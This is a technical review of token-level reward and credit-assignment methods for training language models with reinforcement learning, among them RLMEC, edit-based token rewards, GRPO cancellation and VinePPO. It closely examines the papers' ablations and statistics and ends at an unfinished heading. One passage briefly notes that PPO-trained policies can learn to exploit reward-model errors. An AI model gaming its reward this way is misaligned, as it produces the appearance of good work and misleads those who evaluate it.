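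*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies a learner that must identify an unknown rule for generating binary tokens. If the training examples show every intermediate token and the class of possible rules is simple enough (it has a finite VC dimension), the number of examples needed does not depend on the length of the chain. But this is supervised learning from correct chains. Each example shows the correct next token at every position, which gives the learner far more information than a score for each of its own tokens would.

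## RLMEC: token rewards from a model that corrects wrong solutions

RLMEC, short for Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint, scores each token of a solution by how likely a second model is to keep it when correcting the solution. Chen, Zhou and colleagues proposed it in January 2024, in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, as a replacement for the single score in PPO. They object to a single score because a response may contain "both desired and undesired components".

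The RLMEC paper adds two more specific criticisms. The tokens that decide whether a solution is right are usually few, so most of the training signal goes to tokens that make no difference. Also, right and wrong solutions to the same problem often share most of their text, so training raises the probability of the shared tokens in the right solution and lowers it in the wrong one.

In one example from the paper, the model has to fill the gap in the series 1.25, 7.5, __, 270, 1620. It correctly writes that each number is six times the previous one, but then chooses option B (65) instead of option C (45). Only the final letter needs to change, but critic-free PPO penalizes every token of the explanation as much as the letter. PPO with a critic did no better here, because it gave the earlier tokens lower rewards than the later ones. An exact critic would have shown the drop in expected reward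 at the letter.

### How RLMEC scores a token

Chen and colleagues sample solutions from the model they want to train. They give Claude 2, a stronger model that Anthropic released in 2023, some of the wrong solutions, each with the question, a reference solution and a few handwritten examples of good corrections. Claude 2 identifies the first wrong step, then rewrites the solution with as few changes as possible. They train a copy of the starting model to do both tasks using Claude 2's output, and this copy becomes the reward model.

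The reward model writes its correction one token at a time, so it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the one in the original solution. RLMEC turns the original token's probability into a reward. An ordinary language model's probabilities would be a poor guide to correctness, because a good token gets a low probability if several others would work as well. RLMEC trains the reward model on minimal corrections to avoid this problem. The model learns to copy whatever is right, so a low probability should mean that the token needs to change.

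For token $a_t$ in a solution $y$ to question $q$, with reference solution $y^*$, the reward is

$$R_t = \text{clip}\left(P_\text{RM}(a_t \mid q, y^*, y, a_{<t}) - 0.5,\ \alpha,\ \beta\right)$$

where $a_{<t}$ is the original text before the token. The limits depend on whether the solution is right. In a wrong solution, $\alpha = -0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, so a token can lose up to 0.1 and never gains anything. In a right solution, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so a token can gain up to 0.5 and never loses anything.

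In another of the paper's examples, a waiter has 12 customers, 15 leave and 14 arrive. The right answer is 11, but before training the model writes "12-15=3 customers left", then "14+3=17", and answers 17. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Token | Probability | Minus 0.5 | Reward in a wrong solution | Reward in a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.97 | +0.47 | 0 | +0.47 |
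| "3" (after 12-15=) | 0.04 | −0.46 | −0.10 | 0 |
| "left" | 0.98 | +0.48 | 0 | +0.48 |
| "17" (after 14+3=) | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| "17" (final answer) | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |

The waiter's solution is wrong, so the fourth column applies. Most of its tokens get 0, and the penalties fall on the numbers. Clipping removes much of the detail, since every token with a probability below 0.4 gets the maximum penalty of 0.1. The reward for the "17" in the middle depends on whether the reward model's prediction is influenced more by the preceding text, where 14 + 3 correctly gives 17, or by the reference solution, which leads to 11.

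The last column shows how RLMEC would treat a right answer that rests on a faulty step. The faulty step gets 0 instead of a penalty, while the tokens around it get positive rewards. RLMEC can therefore avoid reinforcing a faulty step that an answer checker misses, but only if the reward model detects it. The reward model was trained on corrections of wrong solutions, so its training included few examples of right answers with faulty steps.

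RLMEC replaces the advantage in PPO's clipped objective with $R_t$. It uses no critic or baseline, and a token's update depends only on its own reward, not on later rewards. Unlike the usual policy gradient, RLMEC therefore does not penalize a true but unhelpful opening for the mistakes that follow it.

The training data are also fixed. In Chen and colleagues' published code, the sampling, corrections and token rewards are all complete before policy training begins. The policy then makes a single pass over the data, whereas PPO normally keeps generating new responses as the model changes. In these respects RLMEC is closer to fine-tuning with token weights than to PPO.

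### The imitation term

Penalizing the "3" in the waiter's solution makes that token less likely but doesn't show the policy what should replace it. RLMEC therefore adds a second loss term that trains the policy to imitate the reward model's corrected version of each wrong solution.

This term also treats tokens unequally. An algorithm computes the Levenshtein distance between the original and the correction, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The new tokens in the correction form a set $\mathcal{T}$, and each token gets the weight

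$$W_t = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } a_t \in \mathcal{T} \\ \phi\gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a weight, not the discount factor, and $\phi$ reduces the influence of unchanged text. A minimal correction of the waiter's solution might change 3 to −3, "14+3=17" to "14-3=11", and the final answer to 11. The changed tokens would get the full weight. Deleted tokens don't appear in the corrected text, so the imitation term cannot emphasize deletions.

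RLMEC thus gives the policy both a penalty for the wrong token and an example of the right one. Token-level rewards require only the penalty, so it is important to find out how much each contributes.

### Results against PPO

Chen and colleagues tested RLMEC on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For question answering, they fine-tuned LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023. For mathematics, they used MAmmoTH, a 2023 model built on LLaMA 2. Both models had already been trained on the questions reused in the experiment. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks in each subject.

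| Method | QA, 7B | Mathematics, 7B | QA, 13B | Mathematics, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.89 | 36.95 | 64.70 | 41.04 |
| Critic-free PPO | 55.69 | 35.78 | 64.61 | 40.86 |
| PPO with a critic | 58.58 | 36.36 | – | – |
| Imitation of the model's own right solutions | 60.81 | 36.94 | 65.31 | 41.30 |
| The same, plus the reward model's corrections | 60.85 | 38.12 | 66.30 | 42.96 |
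| RLMEC | 62.12 | 38.23 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

RLMEC has the highest average in every column. At 7B, it beats critic-free PPO by 6.43 points in question answering and 2.45 in mathematics. It beats PPO with a critic by 3.54 and 1.87 points on the same tasks. The table has no 13B figures for PPO with a critic, but RLMEC beats critic-free PPO at that size by 4.00 points in question answering and 3.45 in mathematics.

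However, every PPO run scored lower than the model it started from. In question answering at 7B, critic-free PPO lost 3.20 points and RLMEC gained 3.23, so about half of the gap between them comes from PPO's decline. About two-thirds of that decline came from one benchmark, OpenBookQA, which has only 500 test questions.

It is hard to tell whether PPO failed because of its coarse reward or because of its settings. The appendix gives a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, one epoch, and batch sizes of 128 for question answering and 768 for mathematics. It lists no settings specific to PPO, such as the critic's learning rate or the KL penalty weight, and describes no tuning of the PPO baselines.

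The comparison with imitation is more informative because imitation keeps the corrections but removes reinforcement learning. In mathematics at 7B, imitation scored 38.12 and RLMEC 38.23. This difference is negligible, since the number of test questions alone gives such an average a standard error of about 0.7 points. RLMEC has a clearer lead at 13B, by 2.31 points in question answering and 1.35 in mathematics. Even there, imitation achieved 41% of RLMEC's improvement over the starting model in question answering and 59% in mathematics.

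The models' age also limits how useful these results are to a developer in 2026. The 7B starting model solved 10.48% of the problems in MATH, and RLMEC raised this to 11.16%. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary GRPO to train a Qwen model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and it solved 69.8% of the MATH problems it was tested on. A model that fails most problems has far more to learn from a stronger model's corrections.

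### The ablation

For the 13B models, Chen and colleagues also removed parts of RLMEC one at a time and reported the effect on four benchmarks. ECQA tests common sense and ARC tests science, both with multiple-choice questions. The other two are GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems, and the mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Version | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
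|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| Without token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Imitation only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Without imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

The row without token-level supervision keeps both reinforcement learning and imitation, so it comes closest to isolating the effect of the signal's granularity. The effect is small. Accuracy on ECQA falls from 79.49 to 78.81, a difference of 15 questions out of 2,194. The number of correct answers falls by 16 out of 2,376 on ARC and by 6 out of 974 on MMLU mathematics, and rises by 3 out of 1,319 on GSM8K.

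Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. If two models disagree on one ECQA question in ten, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points, as large as the drop. That estimate accounts only for the choice of test questions, and scores could also vary between training runs. However, scores on three of the four benchmarks moved in the direction Chen and colleagues predicted, so token-level supervision may help a little.

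Removing imitation has a much larger effect. GSM8K accuracy falls to 7.35%, and MMLU mathematics falls to 20.12%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. All four scores are lower than the starting model's, so token rewards alone made the model worse, even though the reward model that produced them had access to reference solutions.

Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the search space, since a model that learns only from token rewards has to find the right behaviour for itself. The fixed data probably made this harder. A model that samples new solutions during training can try a replacement token and be rewarded if it works, but RLMEC rewards only solutions from before training.

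Chen and colleagues instead suggest that the GSM8K rows reflect overfitting by the versions without token-level supervision, because GSM8K's training questions were part of the training data and MMLU's were not. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the GSM8K gains amount to only three questions in one row and about five in the other.

### What else differed from PPO

RLMEC's rewards contain more information than the PPO baseline's. Its reward model uses a full reference solution, so it can detect a wrong intermediate value that an answer checker would miss. It also learned how to correct mistakes from examples by Claude 2, a much stronger model than those in the experiment. Either advantage could explain a better result, an ambiguity that He and colleagues identified in such comparisons. A cleaner test would give every token in a response the sum of RLMEC's token rewards,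 so that only the placement of the information differed.

A larger reward model did not always help. Pairing the 7B policy with a 13B reward model instead of a 7B one lowered the question-answering score from 62.12 to 61.32 and the mathematics score from 38.23 to 37.46. The 13B policy also did best with a reward model of its own size. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reward model with the same origin as the policy produces a similar distribution of text. This matters when rewards are based on token probabilities, because a different model may give a low probability to a correct but unfamiliar phrase.

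*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also uses edits to produce token rewards, but for instruction following rather than reasoning.

### Corrections without token rewards

If most of RLMEC's gain comes from imitation, a simpler method could keep the corrections and leave out the token rewards. Intervention Training, introduced in *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), does this without a stronger teacher. A model compares its own failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a single replacement step. It learns to imitate these replacements, then trains with ordinary GRPO.

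Yang and colleagues first checked whether the corrections work. They took 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model reached the right answer in 0.0713% of continuations from its original wrong step and in 1.56% of continuations from the replacement.

Most of that improvement depended on the reference solution. Without it, the model's replacements led to a right answer only 0.171% of the time, about a ninth as often as with it. When a larger model with 30 billion parameters wrote the replacements, also with the reference solution, they led to a right answer 2.87% of the time. In this setting, access to the reference solution mattered more than a stronger corrector. RLMEC had both advantages over its PPO baseline.

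Yang and colleagues report an average score of 33.72 after training, compared with 28.26 for GRPO alone. One of the five numbers in each average is the success rate on the training problems, where the gap is largest. On the four test benchmarks alone, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0, so the gain is about 3 points instead of 5.5.

Models trained to imitate the reference solutions directly before GRPO averaged 21.2 on the four tests, below the original model's 25.1. Yang and colleagues point out that the model is unlikely to write such solutions itself, and that imitating them makes its later output more random. A correction changes fewer than 200 tokens in a typical solution of nearly 7,000, so the model mostly trains on its own writing. This is a good reason to keep edits small, whether or not they also supply token rewards.

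Stopping the imitation at the correction also helped. The model solved 202 of 235 problems at least once after imitating solutions up to and including the replacement step, compared with 111 after imitating the whole corrected solution. RLMEC also imitates the whole solution, but it gives unchanged tokens less weight.

### Does shared text cause a conflict?

Chen and colleagues did not measure the opposite updates that whole-response rewards can give to text shared by correct and incorrect solutions, so RLMEC's results do not show whether those updates are harmful. Later researchers have examined the problem in GRPO, which also gives every token of a response the same score.

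Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DaGRPO*, write the conflict as a formula. Suppose a right response $j$ and a wrong response $k$ both contain the token $w$ after exactly the same text $h$. The combined update for that token is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{A_j}{|o_j|} + \frac{A_k}{|o_k|}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w \mid h)$$

where $A_j$ is positive, $A_k$ is negative, and $|o_j|$ and $|o_k|$ are the lengths of the responses in tokens. Xie and colleagues argue that these opposing pushes can wipe out the signal for useful patterns or make training oscillate.

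But cancellation is often correct. Opposing scores on a shared opening average out to the credit it should get, as in the two-step example. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that GRPO in effect scores a shared opening by the mean reward of the responses that begin with it. This mean is an estimate of the opening's value, though a rough one because the group is small.

The formula does have a problem with length. If the right response has 200 tokens and the wrong one 400, with advantages of +1 and −1, the sum is 1/200 − 1/400 = +1/400. The shared token becomes more likely only because the wrong response was longer. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group instead, as some versions of GRPO do, removes this effect.

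Responses can also conflict when their openings differ, because the same parameters produce all of them. A penalty on a correct equation in a wrong solution may lower the probability of a similar equation in a right one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on three small models in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question they applied one GRPO update, checked how much more likely the right responses had become, and then reset the model.

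For some questions, the right responses became only slightly more likely, or became less likely. The increases were usually much larger when Deng and colleagues removed the penalties on wrong responses. The smallest increases were on questions where a wrong response was nearly correct, or had the right answer in the wrong format. This supports the complaint about shared text, at least for some questions.

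The penalties can still do more good than harm. When Deng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct responses only, its average accuracy was 1.3% lower than with GRPO. They improved on GRPO for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters by keeping the penalties but weakening them for the tokens that most reduced the likelihood of correct responses. This method needed no reference solutions or teacher.

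The same effect may help explain a strange result in the RLMEC paper. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, reduced the 7B model's average mathematics score from 36.95 to 24.49. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to poor-quality pairs. Deng and colleagues note that DPO's penalties can also lower the probability of the better response.

Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that cancellation helps GRPO to assign credit. They measured each token's probability before and after an update and found that nearly half moved in the opposite direction to the score of their response. To a first approximation, the change for token $j$ is

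$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\left(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability. The first term is the effect of the token's own score. The sum is the effect of all the other tokens, which can outweigh it.

Two tokens influence each other mainly when they are the same word and the model was unsure of both. Their influence is roughly $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$ times the similarity of their contexts, where $p_j$ and $p_k$ are the probabilities the model gave them. The product $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$ is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001 when both are 0.99. Updates to a word that appears equally often in right and wrong responses therefore cancel, while a word that is more common in right responses becomes more likely.

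Cheng and colleagues tested whether the surviving changes were useful by sampling continuations with and without particular tokens. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely improved the chance of success more than tokens it had made less likely, in both correct and incorrect responses. However, the difference was only on the order of thousandths.

They also changed how the training code divides responses into batches. Putting right and wrong responses into separate batches worsened performance. Many systems split responses at random, which scatters answers to the same question across several updates. Keeping those answers together raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.9 to 33.7 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.1 to 50.2 for a 4-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model improved more, from 37.8 to 42.3, but its baseline run had collapsed during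 training.

With separate batches, the model still receives the opposing pushes, but one after the other. The experiment therefore shows that it is better to apply them together. It does not show that every penalty on shared text is useful, and Deng and colleagues' results with weaker penalties suggest that some are not.

The best results supporting the opposite view come from DaGRPO, a method Xie and colleagues built to reduce the conflict. It discards right and wrong responses that are too similar in quality, and it averaged 48.8% on mathematics benchmarks, 4.7 points above GRPO. But it uses GPT-4o to assess quality by comparing each response with a reference solution, and it adds solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 to the training data. As with RLMEC, the gain may come from this extra information.

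Cheng and colleagues' formula also weakens the complaint that unimportant tokens receive most of the training signal. A token that the model was already almost certain to write has a gradient close to zero, so even thousands of such tokens in a response have little effect on training. Uncertain choices of wording are a bigger concern. When Cheng and colleagues trained on right responses alone, the largest increases in probability went to formatting and stock phrases. When they included wrong responses, the increases shifted towards words that carry the reasoning. Some later methods train only on the small share of tokens where the model was most uncertain.

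## Minimal edits in instruction following: separating better data from finer rewards

RLMEC's comparison with PPO did not include a control run in which PPO's reward was based on the same corrections but gave each response only one score. Xu and colleagues ran a similar control in June 2024, but for instruction following rather than reasoning. The model answered requests, such as one for help with handwriting, and a judge picked the better of two answers.

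Before PPO, a reward model usually learns from pairs of responses, each with a label for the preferred one. Xu and colleagues argue that when both responses mix good and bad parts, these labels are hard to get right and carry little information. So they discarded the preferred response in each pair and asked Claude 2 to make the other one more helpful with as few changes as possible. The edited version became the new preferred response, which kept the number of pairs the same. Claude 2 saw no reference answer, and Xu and colleagues assumed every edit was an improvement.

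### From an edit to token rewards

The reward model gives each token a reward $r_t$, and the score of a response $y$ with $T$ tokens is the mean:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

For an original response $y$ and its edited version $y'$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(R(y') - R(y)\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the edit is better. Let $U$ be the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ the tokens that the edit removed and $C'$ the tokens that it added. If the unchanged tokens have the same rewards in both versions, the difference is

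$$R(y') - R(y) = \left(\frac{1}{T'} - \frac{1}{T}\right)\sum_{t \in U} r_t + \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t \in C'} r'_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in C} r_t$$

When the two versions have equal length, the first term is zero and only the changed tokens affect the difference. In one of the paper's examples, a response lists the most common elements in the Earth's crust as oxygen, silicon and iron, and the edit replaces iron with aluminum. If that were the only change in a 50-token response, the difference would be $(r_\text{aluminum} - r_\text{iron})/50$, and training would push those two rewards apart.

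The cancellation is exact only for tokens before the first edit. After that edit, the same token follows different text in the two versions, so the reward model can score it differently. Training can therefore reduce the loss by slightly shifting the rewards of many later tokens, as well as by changing the reward of the wrong word. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their method assigns rewards to the right tokens.

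Claude 2's edits were also not always minimal. In all three appendix examples, the edited response is longer than the original, and an explanation of machine learning grew from about 90 words to about 140. If an edit adds 50 tokens to a 90-token response and changes nothing else, the difference in scores is 50/140 times the gap between the average reward of the new tokens and that of the old ones. Training on this pair lowers the rewards of the original text, even if nothing in it was wrong.

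Xu and colleagues replace PPO's single score at the end of the response with a reward $r_t$ for each token. They leave the critic, GAE and the policy update unchanged, so advantages vary from token to token with either reward.

However, the token-level version may also change the total reward. The reward model compares responses by their mean token reward, but PPO with no discounting sums the token rewards. A 200-token response with a mean reward of 0.10 would total 20, and a 100-token response with a mean of 0.15 would total 15, although the reward model scores the second higher. Xu and colleagues describe no rescaling to prevent this. Their formula for the token rewards also has no KL penalty, and they don't say whether they dropped the penalty or only left it out of the notation.

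### The three-way comparison

Xu and colleagues used the test bed from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which supplies 10,000 instructions for training a reward model, 20,000 for PPO and 805 for evaluation. They trained LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. The win rate is the share of the trained model's answers that Claude, acting as judge, preferred to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

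| Preference data | Reward in PPO | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | One score per response | 46.5 ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs | One score per response | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs | One reward per token | 51.6 ± 1.8 |

The edited data raised the win rate by 4.7 points, and the token rewards added 0.4 points, or about three of the 805 instructions. The second gain is far too small to be a sign of "the importance of token-level rewards", as Xu and colleagues interpret it. In RLMEC's ablation, removing token-level supervision also changed accuracy by less than a point on each benchmark.

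The experiment is too small to show that token rewards have no effect. If ±1.8 is one standard error and the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 95% range for the effect of token rewards then runs from −4.6 to +5.4 points. By the same calculation, the 4.7-point gain from the data is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. Both estimates are probably somewhat more precise than this because the models answered the same instructions, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

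The gain from the data is also less certain because Xu and colleagues probably did not train the baseline model. Their table's caption credits the scores of other models to Dubois and colleagues. PyPI's page for *AlpacaEval*, a later scoring tool from the same Stanford group, lists exactly 46.5 ± 1.8 for the public AlpacaFarm model trained with PPO on human preferences, also with Claude as judge. The 4.7 points may therefore include differences in training code and settings between the two groups. Xu and colleagues did train both models that used edited data, so the comparison between one score per response and token rewards is cleaner.

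The win rate also depends on the judge. The public PPO model wins 41.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 as judge, 46.5% with Claude and 60.2% with ChatGPT. The PyPI page warns that automatic judges may favour longer answers and models trained on the judge's own outputs. Here Claude 2 wrote the edits and Claude judged the results, so part of the gain may come from the reward model learning Claude's preferences. Xu and colleagues do not report answer lengths, but PPO more than doubled the average length in the original AlpacaFarm experiments.

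There is also no run with ordinary pairs and token rewards, although the loss works for any pair of responses. Such a run would have shown whether token rewards help more when the data do not already point to the faulty words.

### Did token rewards halve the training time?

Xu and colleagues report that PPO took 4 hours with the ordinary reward and 2 hours with token rewards, using the same batch size and eight Nvidia A100 processors in both cases. Training the token-level reward model took slightly longer, 0.3 hours instead of 0.2. They attribute the faster PPO training to a denser and more accurate reward.

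The design can't show whether the edited pairs or the token rewards shortened the run from 4 hours to 2. The 4-hour run used ordinary pairs and one score per response, while the 2-hour run used edited pairs and token rewards. Xu and colleagues give no time for the run with edited pairs and one score per response. If that run also took 2 hours, the saving would come from the edited pairs.

The times also depend on when each run stopped, since they measure how long PPO took to reach its best performance. Dubois and colleagues found that win rates rise during PPO and then fall as the model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. An earlier peak can therefore mean either faster learning or earlier exploitation of these errors. Plotting win rate against the number of updates for all three runs would help distinguish the two.

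### The reward model's accuracy

To explain the higher win rates, Xu and colleagues measured how often each reward model gave the better response the higher score. The model trained on ordinary pairs did so 58.2% of the time, and the one trained on edited pairs 85.2%. They say only that the test pairs came from "the evaluation set", so it is unclear whether the pairs were ordinary, edited, or a different kind for each model.

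The higher figure, 85.2%, seems unlikely to come from ordinary pairs with human labels. Dubois and colleagues found that one person's choices matched the majority view of three others only 66% of the time. The best automatic judge on the PyPI page agreed with people 71.0% of the time. A small reward model would probably not reach 85.2% on labels this noisy, but 58.2% is quite plausible.

Edited pairs would be much easier for a model that had trained on them. It could learn to recognize Claude's phrasing or to choose the longer version. Even on ordinary pairs, always choosing the longer answer matches human preferences 62.2% of the time. A reward model trained on ordinary pairs would be at a disadvantage on edited ones, because its training data includes few pairs of nearly identical responses.

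The reported errors are another reason for doubt. The two accuracies, 85.2% and 58.2%, are both reported with an error of ±1.8. If this is a standard error over test pairs, the first accuracy implies about 390 pairs and the second about 750. So either the two test sets differed in size or ±1.8 is not the standard error of these accuracies.

Testing both reward models on both kinds of pairs would settle the question. PPO needs a reward model that can rank the responses the policy generates during training, and neither accuracy figure measures this directly. The win rates are better evidence, and they suggest a much smaller improvement than the rise in accuracy from 58.2% to 85.2% would.

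### Token rewards for search queries

*Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains on another task, predicting a person's next few searches from their search history. Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model labelled each word of the predictions as relevant or irrelevant. A smaller model learned to reproduce these labels and supplied the token rewards for PPO.

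On 2,000 test cases from public AOL search logs, 47.65% of predictions were relevant with ordinary PPO and 50.00% with token rewards. On data from a large commercial search engine, the gain from token rewards was 2.0 to 4.0 points, depending on the test set and the scoring prompt. Those gains are too large to be explained by the choice of test cases. But LLaMA 3 both supplied the labels and judged the final predictions.

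The two ablations do not separate better data from finer rewards, because neither includes PPO with a single score from a reward model trained on word labels. One varies the weight given to word labels, relative to the label for the whole response, in training the reward model. The other varies a penalty for long outputs.

This gap matters because the two methods used different labels. For ordinary PPO, LLaMA 3 gave only an overall verdict on the predictions. For token-level PPO, a different prompt had it assess every word before giving the overall verdict. In a check on 60 examples, LLaMA 3 agreed with people on 91.18% of word labels but only 80.95% of overall verdicts. Token-level PPO may therefore have done better because its labels were more reliable, and a single score based on the word labels might have captured much of the gain.

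The penalty for long outputs was another difference. A relevant token earns a reward of 2 and an irrelevant one earns 1, so ten irrelevant tokens earn more than four relevant ones. Without a correction, the model can raise its reward by writing more. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues report that the model wrote too much when the penalty was weak. They fixed this by reducing the rewards for tokens beyond a suggested length. Ordinary PPO did not need this correction because it got a single score for the whole output.

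### Ablations that favour finer rewards

Other experiments that keep the source of the feedback closer to constant have found that finer rewards help. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) presents a method that learns token-level rewards from preferences. Replacing these rewards with a single learned score per sequence eliminated the method's significant advantage over the baselines. On some datasets it did much worse than the baselines, and its results were generally less stable. The paper concludes that most of the gain came from the token-level form of the reward, not from the use of preferences.

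*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compares PPO with rewards for whole responses, sentences, single tokens and segments, which are longer than a token but shorter than a sentence. Segment rewards worked best. The paper also tests two hybrids in which the reward model is trained at one level and PPO applies its scores at another. One used a whole-response reward model to score segments, and the other used the segment-level reward model to give a single score per response.

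The second hybrid resembles the single-score run in the middle row of Xu and colleagues' comparison. That run kept almost the entire gain, but the hybrid did slightly worse than ordinary whole-response PPO. One possible reason is that Claude 2's edits added new information about what makes a response better, and a single score can convey much of it.

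## VinePPO: the same reward with better estimates of each step's value

VinePPO, a method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, keeps PPO's settings, data and reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer, but replaces the critic's predictions with direct measurements of each step's value. Most of the comparisons so far changed the reward or the data along with the granularity of the signal, so VinePPO is the cleanest available test of whether better credit assignment helps when the reward stays the same.

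### Measuring the value of a partial solution

A language model can resume writing from any point in a text, so the value of a partial solution is easy to measure. VinePPO has the model finish the solution $K$ times and averages the rewards:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\tau^k)$$

Here $\tau^k$ is the $k$-th continuation from the partial solution $s$. Training on one response goes as follows.

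1. The model writes a response, and the code divides it into steps at line breaks or punctuation.
2. From the start of each step, the model writes $K = 9$ continuations, and a program checks their answers.
3. The step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. For the last step, the value after it is the actual reward.
4. Every token in the step gets that advantage in PPO's usual clipped update. The continuations serve only as measurements, and the model does not train on them.

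Suppose a 240-litre tank is one-third full and a pump adds 20 litres a minute. The problem is to find how long the pump takes to fill the tank, and the right answer is 8 minutes. The success counts below are invented. The last column gives the advantages that PPO would compute from the same values with $\lambda = 1$.

| Step | Successes before | Successes after | VinePPO | PPO, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
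| "A third of 240 is 80." | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0 | −0.56 |
| "The tank needs 160 more litres." | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 | +0.33 | −0.56 |
| "160 ÷ 20 = 9." | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | −0.78 | −0.89 |
| "It takes 9 minutes." | 1 of 9 | (reward 0) | −0.11 | −0.11 |

VinePPO assigns most of the penalty to the division and gives the sound step before it a positive advantage. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ penalizes all four steps because the response failed.

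Nine continuations give only a rough estimate. When the chance of success is near 0.5, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.24, so the +0.33 could be partly luck, but the −0.78 is too large to be luck. A single final reward is noisier still, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the smaller of their two models became more accurate as $K$ rose from 1 to 3 to 9.

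In one published example, the problem defines $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$, and asks for $g(4)$. The model tries to find $f(x)$ when $x = 4$, instead of the $x$ that makes $f(x) = 4$. The measurement for that step is −0.6, and for every other step it is 0.

In a less favorable example, the model has to write $\frac{4+3c}{7} + 2$ as a single fraction. Rewriting the sum as $\frac{4+3c}{7} + \frac{14}{7}$ gets −0.3 and combining the numerators gets +0.4, although both steps are correct. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe neither step as meaningfully wrong or insightful. The changes could be sampling noise, or the model may really be more likely to make a mistake after writing the sum that way.

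### Accuracy and speed against PPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two mathematics models, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion), on the MATH and GSM8K datasets. They first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's own solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with PPO or VinePPO. Both methods used 512 responses per update, for 1,000 updates on MATH and 650 on GSM8K.

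The VinePPO experiments used settings tuned for PPO for both methods, which if anything favours PPO. The tuned PPO is a much stronger baseline than the one in the RLMEC experiments, where every PPO run scored below its starting model.

VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO with both models on both datasets. The gap was wider on MATH, the harder dataset, where PPO reached 42.8% with the 7B model. The table shows the average time per update and how much sooner VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH.

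| Model | PPO, seconds per update | VinePPO, seconds per update | Reduction in updates | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The 7B figures are consistent, since 2.8 times fewer updates, each taking 1.9 times as long, would cut training time by a factor of 1.5. The 1.1B figures fit less well. At the average update times in the table, 9 times fewer updates would cut training time by a factor of only 1.9. Update times may have varied over the run, which could explain the mismatch, but the 7B result is safer to quote.

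When methods are compared at equal numbers of training responses, VinePPO sees many more samples of the same reward, because a ten-step response uses 90 extra continuations. The comparison by time accounts for the time these continuations take.

The PPO baseline also used $\lambda = 1$, which worked best among the settings from 0.95 to 1 that Kazemnejad and colleagues tried. VinePPO therefore changed both where the values come from and how they enter the advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, the average gradient is correct even when the critic is poor, so most of VinePPO's benefit presumably came from reducing noise rather than removing bias. This fits the argument that crediting the wrong step largely results from sampling error.

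VinePPO also learned faster when Kazemnejad and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random and its training responses more varied. PPO did not benefit, and its training diverged at a temperature of 1.0.

### What the critic got wrong

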